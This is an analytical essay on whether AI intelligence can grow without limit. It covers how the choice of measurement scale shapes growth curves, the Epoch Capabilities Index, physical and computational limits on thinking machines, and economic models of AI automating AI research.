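Taking a logarithm turns any exponential into a straight line. If A = A₀e^(kt), then log A = log A₀ + kt, which rises by the same amount every year. But if A rises without limit, so does its logarithm, only more slowly.

Suppose a measure A grows hyperbolically, as A = 1/(T − t), with time in years, so that it reaches infinity at date T. One day before T, A is 365, and one second before, it is about 32 million. Its natural logarithm is 5.9 and then 17.3, but it also passes every finite number before T. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does, so if one reaches infinity by a certain date, the other does too. Growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity by a finite date can lose that property when the measure changes. The function e^(t²) eventually overtakes every exponential, but its logarithm,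 t², does not.

Some measures are not similar, because one squeezes the other's infinite range into a finite one. Ord borrows a distinction from physics between infinities that a change of coordinates can remove and those it can't. The first mathematical description of a black hole had a removable infinity at the event horizon and an unremovable one at the centre, though physicists needed decades to establish that the one at the horizon came from the coordinates.

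Ord's example of a measure that can become infinite without unlimited intelligence is mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI system does one-hour tasks, and its success rate rises by one percentage point a month, from 90 to 100 per cent. Its mean time between failures is 10 hours at the start, 20 hours at 95 per cent and 100 hours at 99 per cent. After ten months it is infinite. But the system has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, and another system might solve much harder problems or use much less computing power. Ord says the same of the time horizon, the length of task that an AI usually completes. An infinite time horizon would mean only that the AI was perfectly reliable on the kind of task in the test.

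The percentage can mislead in the opposite direction. When a success rate rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, failures become ten times rarer, which matters a great deal in an autopilot, but on a percentage scale the change looks like the end of progress.

### Item-response theory and the Epoch index

Most measures of AI come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The percentage a system gets right depends on how hard the questions are. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists a version of GPT-5 mini that scored 78 per cent on one mathematics benchmark and 19 per cent on another. To compare systems that took different tests, we need to separate a system's ability from the difficulty of the test.

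Item-response theory, which psychologists use for human exams, does this. In the simplest version, which *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) applies to AI, each model has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73 per cent if ability is one unit higher and 88 per cent if it is two units higher, and falls to 27 per cent if it is one unit lower. Lewis notes that this is essentially the Elo formula, with the model and the question as the two players. One unit of ability corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

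Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a related method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat each benchmark as a single large question:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the same S-shaped curve as above. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then looked for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced them.

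Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks. Suppose an old model scores 27 per cent on an easy test, a newer model scores 88 per cent on that test but 27 per cent on a hard one, and a third model scores 88 per cent on the hard test. If α is 1 for both tests, the newer model is 3 units above the old one, and the third is 3 units above the newer one. The third model is therefore 6 units above the old one, although the two were never given the same test.

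Only differences on the scale affect the predicted scores, so its zero and unit are conventions. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an early language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index has no maximum.

One number fits the data fairly well but not perfectly. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

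Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so that in theory a rise of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis objects that the spacing depends on the choice of σ, the curve that relates capability to benchmark scores. With the logistic curve, a model needs exactly twice as much extra capability to go from 80 to 90 per cent on a benchmark as from 50 to 60. With a straight line between 0 and 100 per cent, the two steps would be equal. Ho and colleagues tried both versions, and Lewis reports that they explain almost the same share of the variation in scores, 86.4 and 86.8 per cent. The data therefore can't show that equal steps on the index are equal steps in capability, though Lewis thinks the broad picture would look much the same under either curve.

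Temperature once had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand differently, so thermometers that used them gave slightly different scales. Scientists arrived at absolute temperature only after a long back-and-forth between theory and measurement. Lewis thinks AI might follow the same path, but no theory yet does for intelligence what thermodynamics did for heat.

### Why test scores follow an S-curve

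Suppose capability C rises steadily by v units a year, with no limit. If s is a model's score on one benchmark, as a fraction, the equation for the index implies that

ds/dt = αv × s(1 − s)

This is the logistic equation, with a ceiling of 1, or 100 per cent. The ceiling comes from the test, so the curve would flatten even if capability kept rising forever.

Other choices of σ lead to much the same result. A score can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent, so if the first models in a series fail nearly every question and the last pass nearly every one, the curve must be flat at both ends. The middle can be lopsided or have steps, depending on the questions. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that if all the questions are about equally hard, the test is sensitive only to a narrow range of ability, and scores rise steeply as models cross that range. Questions that vary widely in difficulty give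 a longer, gentler rise.

Jumps in benchmark scores are just as hard to interpret. Lizka Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems, where a jump of 20 percentage points means solving 60 more. The model may have become better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems require.

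A plateau well below 100 per cent would be better evidence of a real limit, if the test is sound. Some benchmarks contain many faulty questions or answers, which make a perfect score unattainable.

### Does intelligence rise with the logarithm of computing power?

A common argument for diminishing returns is that intelligence rises only with the logarithm of computing power and data. Each equal gain would then take ten times as much of both, or some other fixed multiple. The work of Ho and colleagues gives this claim some support. They used the formula

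C = k log F + b

where F is the computing power used in training, b stands for the quality of the algorithms and log is the natural logarithm. To estimate k, they compared larger and smaller models within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models in a family share the same algorithms and data. The average was 0.168, which means that ten times the computing power adds 0.39 units of capability. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 units. To close it with computing power alone would take about 500 times as much. The estimate is rough, because the three families give values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, and the multiple then ranges from about 190 to 6,300.

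The same reasoning applies to data if developers increase data and computing power together. For instance, if data grows as the square root of computing power, its logarithm grows half as fast, so if capability plotted against the logarithm of one is a straight line, it is also a straight line against the logarithm of the other. Such a trend can't show which of the two caused the improvement.

The main objection is that the logarithm comes from the scale. C measures the log of the odds of success, so on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the odds are proportional to e^C, and therefore to F^0.168. They grow exponentially whenever computing power does. If we measure capability as e^(C/k) instead, it is proportional to computing power, with no diminishing returns. For any steady rise of capability with computing power, we can choose one scale that makes the relation logarithmic and another that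 makes it proportional.

The claim is still informative despite this objection. Ho and colleagues built their scale without any data on computing power, so nothing guaranteed that capability would rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of computing power. Once the scale is fixed, the formula also predicts that the next tenfold increase in computing power will add as much capability as the last, which could prove false. But three families of four models each, all from one company, are weak evidence for a general law, and even a perfect fit would not show that intelligence has diminishing returns on every reasonable scale.

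The claim is most misleading when intelligence is measured in IQ points. Lewis explains that traditional IQ tests rank people and then assign scores so that the results follow a bell curve. With an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the top person among eight billion would score about 195. An IQ of 1,000 corresponds to no rank in any human population, so calculating the computing power needed to reach it has no clear meaning. If each tenfold increase in computing power added 50 points, going from 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases, which sounds like a physical barrier only if a score of 1,000 is assumed to mean something.

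### Which claims survive a change of scale

Claims about the shape of a curve usually depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. The same progress can be exponential, linear or logistic, and an inflection point on one scale may be missing on another. Diminishing returns can also disappear when the scale changes, and Chalmers partly conceded that the same is true of his proportionality thesis. Growth to infinity by a fixed date remains when a measure is replaced by its logarithm, but not when mean time between failures is replaced by percentage correct, which cannot exceed 100.

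A curve has a definite shape if its units matter in themselves. For this reason, Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad summary of AI progress. But AI revenue could grow exponentially while the underlying ability grows in some other way.

Claims that depend only on how systems rank remain true on any scale that preserves the ranking. These include claims about when a machine first passed the best human at a task and how much computing power it needed. If new systems are no better than old ones at anything, progress has stopped on every such scale. A claim that there is a ceiling also remains true if the ceiling is defined as a level of performance that no system ever passes, such as perfect play in chess, rather than as a number. Whether that level is above the best human also depends only on ranking.

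The word "far" in the definition of superintelligence is harder to justify, because a system can be far above people on one scale and barely above them on another. The stricter definition by Genewein and colleagues avoids this problem because it requires a machine to beat a large group of experts, which we could check without a unit of intelligence.

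## Physical, computational and informational limits on any thinking machine

Some limits on thinking machines can be stated without a scale for measuring intelligence, because they are expressed in units such as joules, computing steps or days. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds that would hold even for a superintelligence. Physics limits the energy, speed and storage of any computer. The world runs in real time, so a machine has to wait for the results of any experiment that can't be simulated accurately. Some arrangements of matter are impossible, and building the others takes time and energy. Measurements are incomplete and imprecise. Some problems take too many steps to solve exactly, and some questions in mathematics and logic can't be answered by any program. The list has no figures, and Genewein and colleagues say it gives little help in deciding whether a superintelligence could,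 for example, cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. How close a limit is has to be worked out case by case.

### Energy, matter and the speed of light

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^(−23) joules per kelvin. At room temperature (300 K) this is 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules. A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which would be enough for 7 × 10^21 erasures a second at this minimum.

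Hutter cites estimates that the brain performs 10^15 to 10^16 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part) a second. A conventional chip takes something like 1,000 to 10,000 elementary steps on single bits to do one of these. On that basis, the brain's equivalent is 10^18 to 10^20 bit operations a second, and Landauer's limit is 70 to 7,000 times higher. Comparing the limit directly with the floating-point estimates gives a ratio of 700,000 to 7 million, but that treats each floating-point operation as a single bit operation.

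Even this is rough, because neurons don't do decimal arithmetic and the estimates come from counting neurons and synapses, extrapolating simulations of tiny parts of the brain, and comparing speech-recognition programs with the auditory cortex. Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information, and in principle a computer can avoid most erasures by keeping enough intermediate results to run its calculation backwards. Nor does a count of operations measure intelligence, since a badly written program can use many operations to achieve very little.

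A machine also isn't limited to the brain's 20 watts. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. Computers using all of it at Landauer's limit would perform between 70 million and 7 billion times as many bit operations as all human brains combined. Engineers may never get near that. The writer Raye points out in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that chip components have almost reached the smallest size at which they can work, so efficiency gains could stall much earlier.

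Quantum mechanics sets a separate limit on speed. A physical system needs a minimum time to change from one distinguishable state to another, and the more energy it has, the shorter that time is. Hans Bremermann estimated in the 1960s that a kilogram of matter could process at most about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second. Seth Lloyd's 2000 calculation, based on a later theorem, gives 5.4 × 10^50 steps a second. Jacob Bekenstein found a similar limit on how much information a given space with a given energy can hold. The table applies these limits to a machine with the power, mass and volume of a human brain.

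| Limit | What it caps | Highest possible value | Human brain, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | Bits erased with 20 watts | 7 × 10^21 a second | 10^18 to 10^20 bit operations a second |
| Lloyd | Steps in 1.4 kg of matter | 8 × 10^50 a second | 10^18 to 10^20 bit operations a second |
| Bekenstein | Bits stored | 2 × 10^42 | Perhaps 10^15 |
| Speed of light | Speed of signals | 300 million metres a second | About 100 metres a second in fast nerve fibres |

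Lloyd's figure is at least 10^30 times the brain's rate, but it is not a realistic target because the computer would have to turn its entire mass into energy, at a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees. Landauer's limit is more relevant to machines that have to stay solid.

The speed of light matters mainly for large machines. A fast nerve signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide, and light covers 450 kilometres in that time. A machine the size of a small country could send a signal from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does. A signal would take 43 milliseconds to cross a machine as wide as Earth, so a line of thought that had to involve every part at each step could take only about 23 steps a second. The parts could still work very fast on separate problems.

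Hutter distinguishes two ways for computing power to grow. Engineers can make a fixed amount of matter compute better until they reach "computronium", the best possible computer per unit of matter, or they can turn more matter into computers until they run out of material within reach. He thinks the laws of physics probably rule out a true singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time. But today's computers are so far from the limits that he thinks turning the planet into computronium would come reasonably close to one.

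### Exhaustive search and P versus NP

A large increase in computing power can produce only a small increase in what a machine can solve. In a game where the player to move always has 35 options, roughly the average in chess, a program that tries every move must examine 35^d lines of play to look d turns ahead. Looking two turns further multiplies the work by 35², or 1,225, so a thousandfold increase in computing power extends the search by slightly less than two turns (log 1,000 / log 35 = 1.94).

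Physics limits how far ahead a computer can look in chess by checking every line of play. A computer with the mass of Earth that had run at Lloyd's limit since the Big Bang, using only one step for each line, would have looked about 60 turns ahead. A game in which each side makes 40 moves lasts 80 turns.

But the ceiling of 60 turns applies only to exhaustive search, which is a poor way to play chess. A program can skip lines that a sensible opponent would never allow. In the best case, this reduces the work to about 35^(d/2), so the same thousandfold increase adds nearly four turns. Many lines also lead to the same position. Chess has only about 5 × 10^44 legal positions, compared with some 10^123 lines of 80 turns, and a program with enough memory could evaluate each position once. Genewein and colleagues note that brute force fails in nearly every realistic problem, and that progress has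 come from more efficient search, for example with learned estimates of which positions are worth examining.

Computer scientists have made the question of whether there is always a better method precise by asking whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm always solves in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. NP is the class in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check that quickly. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast general solution.

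Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* uses a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden as an example. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units, and anyone with the map could check its length. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528. In May 2004, after the equivalent of 85 years of computing on a single computer, they proved that Helsgaun's route was the shortest.

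If P ≠ NP, no method can find the shortest tour through every possible set of places in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the number of places. Raye says this limit would apply to every possible reasoner. But it would not prevent a machine from solving the cases that matter in practice, or from getting very close to the best answer. Helsgaun's route was already known to be within 0.01% of the optimum eleven months before the proof was complete. Genewein and colleagues likewise point out that complexity limits in general often describe only the worst case.

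P ≠ NP would also allow exponential growth slow enough not to matter in practice, even for fairly large problems. A method that takes 1.001^n steps needs about 22,000 steps for n = 10,000, which a computer can do almost instantly. But at n = 100,000 it needs more than 10^43.

People face the same limit, so P ≠ NP does not place the ceiling near human ability. But it may narrow the gap between what a fast mind and a slow one can solve. If a problem requires trying every combination of yes-or-no choices, a machine a million times faster than a person can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million.

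### Assumed limits that fell in 2026

P ≠ NP implies little about actual running times, so computer scientists adopted sharper assumptions. Several of these assumptions turned out to be false in October 2026.

One concerned the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of work had improved it only slightly. The 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent. A similar hypothesis put the lowest possible exponent at 3 for finding the shortest path between every pair of n points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm, which the two researchers then simplified and strengthened.

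Earlier researchers had shown how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into counting triangles in a network, which amounts to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the product are needed. They had meant these conversions mostly as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. The new algorithm skips operations used only for the unneeded entries, so the same conversions now speed up 3SUM and shortest paths. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other multiplication formulas and failed.

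For a billion numbers, going from n² to n^1.9992 steps saves only 1.6 per cent of the work, even if the new method has no extra overhead. Halving the work would take about 10^376 numbers. The exponents may come down further, but so far the change has removed the theoretical barrier without much effect on practical computing.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted later that month. It concerns puzzles with n on/off switches and rules that each mention at most three of them. For example, a rule might require switch 4 to be off unless switch 7 or switch 9 is on. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the hypothesis was that deciding whether any setting of the switches obeys all the rules takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both published algorithms whose running time has an exponent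 that grows slightly more slowly than n.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, describe one of OpenAI's methods for counting the solutions to a puzzle. If 100 switches split into two groups of 50 with no rule linking them, we could count the good settings of each group and multiply the two counts, which means trying 2 × 2^50 settings instead of 2^100. Hard puzzles don't split this way, so the algorithm builds a family of related puzzles, some of which nearly do, and uses their counts to work out the original's, much as two points on a straight line determine the rest of it.

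They also calculated how large a puzzle must be before OpenAI's sharpest proof guarantees an advantage over trying every setting. For puzzles with at most a few rules per switch, the total number of switches and rules would have to be so large that writing it down would take more than a billion binary digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe, around 10^80, takes only 266.

A weaker limit may well survive. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, the exponent cannot fall to a smaller power of the puzzle's size, such as n^0.99. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many results derived from the refuted hypothesis still follow from this one, with slightly smaller exponents. Russell Impagliazzo, who had proposed the refuted hypothesis with Mohan Paturi, told AFP that almost nobody would notice any immediate consequences (*Shock, vindication,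 regret*, The Standard). Ryan Williams, who had long doubted that hypothesis, thought its refutation might allow much more efficient computing in many settings.

These cases suggest that decades of failed attempts are weak evidence for a limit, at least when nearly all the attempts came from human researchers. Proved limits are much rarer. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, an OpenAI preprint of November 2026 claims an exponent of exactly 2.25 for multiplying two n × n tables, the operation that takes up most of the work in a neural network. A proof-checking program has verified part of the argument, but independent specialists have yet to confirm the rest. If the proof holds, no method can have an exponent below 2.25, but that limit is lower than the previous record of about 2.37 and far lower than the textbook method's exponent of 3. The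 same proof would show that checking a list for duplicates takes slightly more than a fixed number of logic gates per item. Nobody had previously proved even this much for general circuits on a comparable problem.

### Weather and the limits of prediction

A forecaster with unlimited computing power would still need to know the present state of the system. In a chaotic system, small errors in that knowledge grow exponentially. If an error doubles every D days, an initial error e₀ reaches the largest tolerable error E after

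t = D × log₂(E/e₀)

If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements twice as precise extend the forecast by two days, and measurements a thousand times as precise extend it by 20. Raye adds that quantum uncertainty sets an absolute minimum for the initial error. Better reasoning can extract more from the same measurements, but it can't supply information they don't contain.

The atmosphere may be harder to predict than the formula suggests. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. In a standard model of turbulence, each halving of a feature's size cuts the time an error takes to spread to the next size up by 37 per cent. Suppose the last and largest step takes five days. Measuring ever finer detail then extends the forecast range to 5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … days, which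 never exceeds 13.5. If the range grew with the logarithm of precision, it would have no upper limit. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting the weather on a particular day at about two weeks.

In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to forecast the weather of 2020. They adjusted the starting conditions of each forecast until it matched the weather that followed. Errors at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

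No forecaster could have used these starting conditions at the time, since finding them required knowing the later weather. The test can show whether good enough starting conditions would allow longer forecasts only if GraphCast behaves like the real atmosphere. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21 per cent, after four days. Some of the adjustments had evidently compensated for GraphCast's faults. Selz and Craig had also found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors, the process behind Lorenz's limit. A model without that process could make the atmosphere look predictable for much longer than it is. The experiment makes the two-week figure less secure but doesn't provide a better one.

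Even a firm two-week limit would apply only to the weather on particular days. Anyone can predict years ahead that July in Madrid will be hotter than January. Raye extends the argument about chaos to ecosystems and economies but gives no estimate of how far ahead either could be predicted.

### Facts that only experiments can supply

Some questions can't be answered from existing data, however much of it a reasoner has. Raye cites Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies when data can reveal causes. Suppose hospital records show that 60 per cent of patients who took a drug recovered, compared with 40 per cent of those who didn't. The drug may work, or it may do nothing and healthier patients may have been more likely to take it. If nobody recorded how healthy the patients were beforehand, both explanations can fit the records exactly, and a million more records of the same kind won't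 help. A trial that assigns the drug at random can distinguish between them, because recovery rates should then differ only if the drug works.

Raye concludes that a superintelligence sealed in a room with all of humanity's data would eventually have to come out and intervene in the world. That seems right, but nobody knows how much it could work out first. It might be able to use chemistry to work out whether a drug could act on a disease, and the records might contain an accident, such as a shortage of the drug at some hospitals, that works like a random trial. But most past events have left no trace from which anyone could reconstruct them.

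A better experimenter can also learn more from each test. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no tests can single out one of a million hypotheses. If each test takes a month, an experimenter who can design them all in advance may be able to run them at the same time, but no amount of intelligence makes an individual test finish sooner. If a project spends 90 per cent of its time on thought and 10 per cent on waiting for results, infinitely fast thought makes it only ten times faster, unless the thinker also finds a way to wait less.

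### Does a limit have to be near?

Kelly asked why humans should not already be at the limit of reason, or just below it. The physical limits give this idea little support. Raye thinks the human brain has come close to what physics allows, but a machine need not fit inside a skull or run on 20 watts, and Raye grants that intelligence could go far beyond the human level. P ≠ NP, if true, constrains both people and machines. Weather forecasting is the best case for a nearby ceiling, but even its two-week limit is far beyond what people managed without computers, though not far beyond today's best forecasts.

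Counting the operations left before a physical limit can also overstate how much room ability has to grow. In the game with 35 possible moves per turn, a factor of 10^30 in computing power allows only 19 more turns of exhaustive search. In the formula of Ho and colleagues, where ten times the computing power adds 0.39 units of capability, the same factor adds about 12 units, or 11 times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This extrapolation goes too far beyond the formula's data to be trusted, but it shows how a physical limit could be enormously far away in computing power and only moderately far away in ability.

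The method used to build a machine could impose a lower ceiling. Ord distinguishes limits of intelligence itself from limits of an algorithmic paradigm, and notes that even the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best intelligence the same computing power could support. Such a limit would be a plateau in the sense used here, and its height cannot be estimated from the laws of physics. Ord adds that there may also be a limit on how fast intelligence can grow, whatever level it has reached.

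Exponential growth in computing power must end, and sooner than the size of these numbers suggests. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. At that pace, growth by a factor of 10^30 takes 50 years. Using the entire mass of Earth instead of 1.4 kilograms of matter would allow only another 41 years of growth.

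## Models of AI improving AI, and measured returns to research

If AI systems take over the research that makes AI better, progress may not continue at the pace of the past decade. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems get better and faster at research, which enlarges the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Older technologies have similar loops. Better chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. The effect of such a loop depends on how much each improvement adds to the next.

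### The exponent r

Many recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe the growth of ideas. As Ord writes it,

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a system needs less computing power to reach a given performance. L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ (at most 1) accounts for crowding, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β (above 0) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With β = 1, a fixed staff adds the same amount to A every year, so A's percentage growth rate falls over time.

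If L never changes, any β above 0 rules out even exponential growth. But suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, H. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers, so L = H × A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × (HA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δH^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

This is the familiar equation dA/dt = kA^r, with k = δH^λ and

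r = 1 + λ − β

So r is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, which means the growing workforce speeds research up more than the shortage of easy ideas slows it down.

Consider two cases in which the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. In the first, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so r = 0.5 and each later doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. In the second, λ = 0.8 and β = 0.3, so r = 1.5 and each later doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before.

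| Doublings of efficiency | Years needed, r = 0.5 | Years needed, r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 75 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 2,470 | 3.4 |

With r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings fit into less than three and a half years.

This version keeps hardware fixed and leaves out money. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two channels: progress in one field of research speeds up others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simulation matched to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 per cent of research in other fields produces infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if tasks are automated fast enough. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives estimates, based on judgement rather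 than measurement, of the chance that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real systems to reach infinity. The modellers claim only that a hyperbola could fit growth better than an exponential over a large part of its course, before something stops it.

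### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

With dA/dt = kA^r, all growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of equation. More generally, let dA/dt = f(A), where f is any function that stays positive. At level A, a small increase dA takes time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the integral of 1/f(A). If the integral is finite, A reaches infinity in that amount of time. If the integral is infinite, A never reaches infinity.

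For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the total time is 1. For f(A) = A log A, the total is infinite, so A never becomes infinite, although it still grows faster than any exponential. A system that starts at 10 reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and roughly 10^20 after three.

Ord suggests how such an equation could arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's productivity is proportional to log A because they learn a little from one another, then multiplying the two gives A log A. He admits that growth would take this form only under narrow conditions, which crowding or a shortage of ideas could easily disrupt. But growth of this general kind becomes much more likely once the model allows for the time each improvement takes.

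### Generation time

Somebody has to design, train and test an AI system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

If each round adds A² to A, then A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over five rounds. If a round takes a year, A is still finite after five years, whereas under the continuous equation dA/dt = A² it reaches infinity after one. More generally, if rounds have a minimum length, only a finite number of them fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so A can't reach infinity by that date.

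Ord proves that A reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so A stays finite at every date, even if every round multiplies it by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 101 years, and A reaches infinity by then even if the nth round adds only 1/n.

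Real rounds of AI improvement vary greatly in length. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fast rounds improve only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and Ord expects them to run out of gains if the slow parts stay the same.

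Rising growth rates therefore don't show that A will become infinite in a finite time. If A grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the pattern continued, A would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would always be finite, though after two years it would be about three trillion times its starting level. Ord doesn't think the absence of a true singularity makes self-improvement safe, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

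### Four phases and a logistic ending

Ord thinks it plausible that each round improves A by a fixed percentage while the generation time falls to some minimum. If there is also a ceiling, growth goes through four phases. In an invented example, each round improves A by 25 per cent.

1. People do the research and a round takes a year. Growth is exponential, with a doubling time of 3.1 years.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. Growth is faster than exponential.
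3. The rounds reach their minimum length, say a month. Growth is exponential again, but A now doubles every 3.1 months.
4. As A nears the ceiling, each round adds a smaller percentage. The curve bends and ends as a logistic.

A thousandfold rise takes 31 rounds, which means 31 years at the first pace and 31 months at the third.

A forecaster would see growth speed up in the second phase and a clean exponential in the third, but could not tell from either how high the ceiling is. Modis's estimate that a ceiling lies 7 to 14 times above the "knee" assumes a single logistic curve. On Ord's path, growth appears to take off because the rounds get shorter, and this take-off has no fixed relation to the ceiling.

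### Six ceilings

Ord lists six things that could stop the growth. The definitions used here make it fairly easy to sort them into plateaus and bounds, though he doesn't do so himself.

| Ceiling | Why growth stops | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an ideal reasoner needs experiments, can lose an unbalanced game and can't predict some chaotic systems | Bounded |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The best possible software and hardware still have only one star's matter and energy nearby | Bounded for a fixed stock of resources |
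| Hardware paradigm | The best silicon chip may be far below the physical limits | Plateau |
| Algorithmic paradigm | The best neural network may make poor use of its computing power | Plateau |
| Training data | The available data lack what some skills require | Plateau |
| Earlier limits | Weaknesses in the AI that starts the process stall it | Plateau |

The resource ceiling is strictly a plateau, because other stars would supply new inputs and restart growth. But expansion beyond the solar system is so slow that the ceiling would act as a bound for a very long time.

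Ord points out that an intelligence explosion could end at any of these ceilings, so two explosions might end at quite different levels of intelligence. People who discuss such explosions often assume that they end only at the first ceiling.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how a loop of AI improving AI could produce a burst of progress and then stall. The code that runs calculations on a chip may already use half of what the chip can do, in which case improving it can at most double its efficiency. Or suppose training consists of two necessary processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, the total would only halve.

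A third possibility is that new algorithms work well only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme version, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where T is the computing power used for training. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 lifts capability from 10 to 100. Raising A further adds nothing unless T also rises, so capability would plateau even if researchers never ran out of good ideas.

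### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Jones's equation also shows how to measure the balance between λ and β. The percentage growth rate of A is proportional to L^λ divided by A^β. For that rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the return to research. In Ord's fully automated case, r is above 1 exactly when the ratio is above 1.

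The best-known measurements are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. They found that continuing to double chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity has also fallen in agriculture, medicine and the US economy as a whole. Ideas therefore get harder to find, which means β is above 0. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same.

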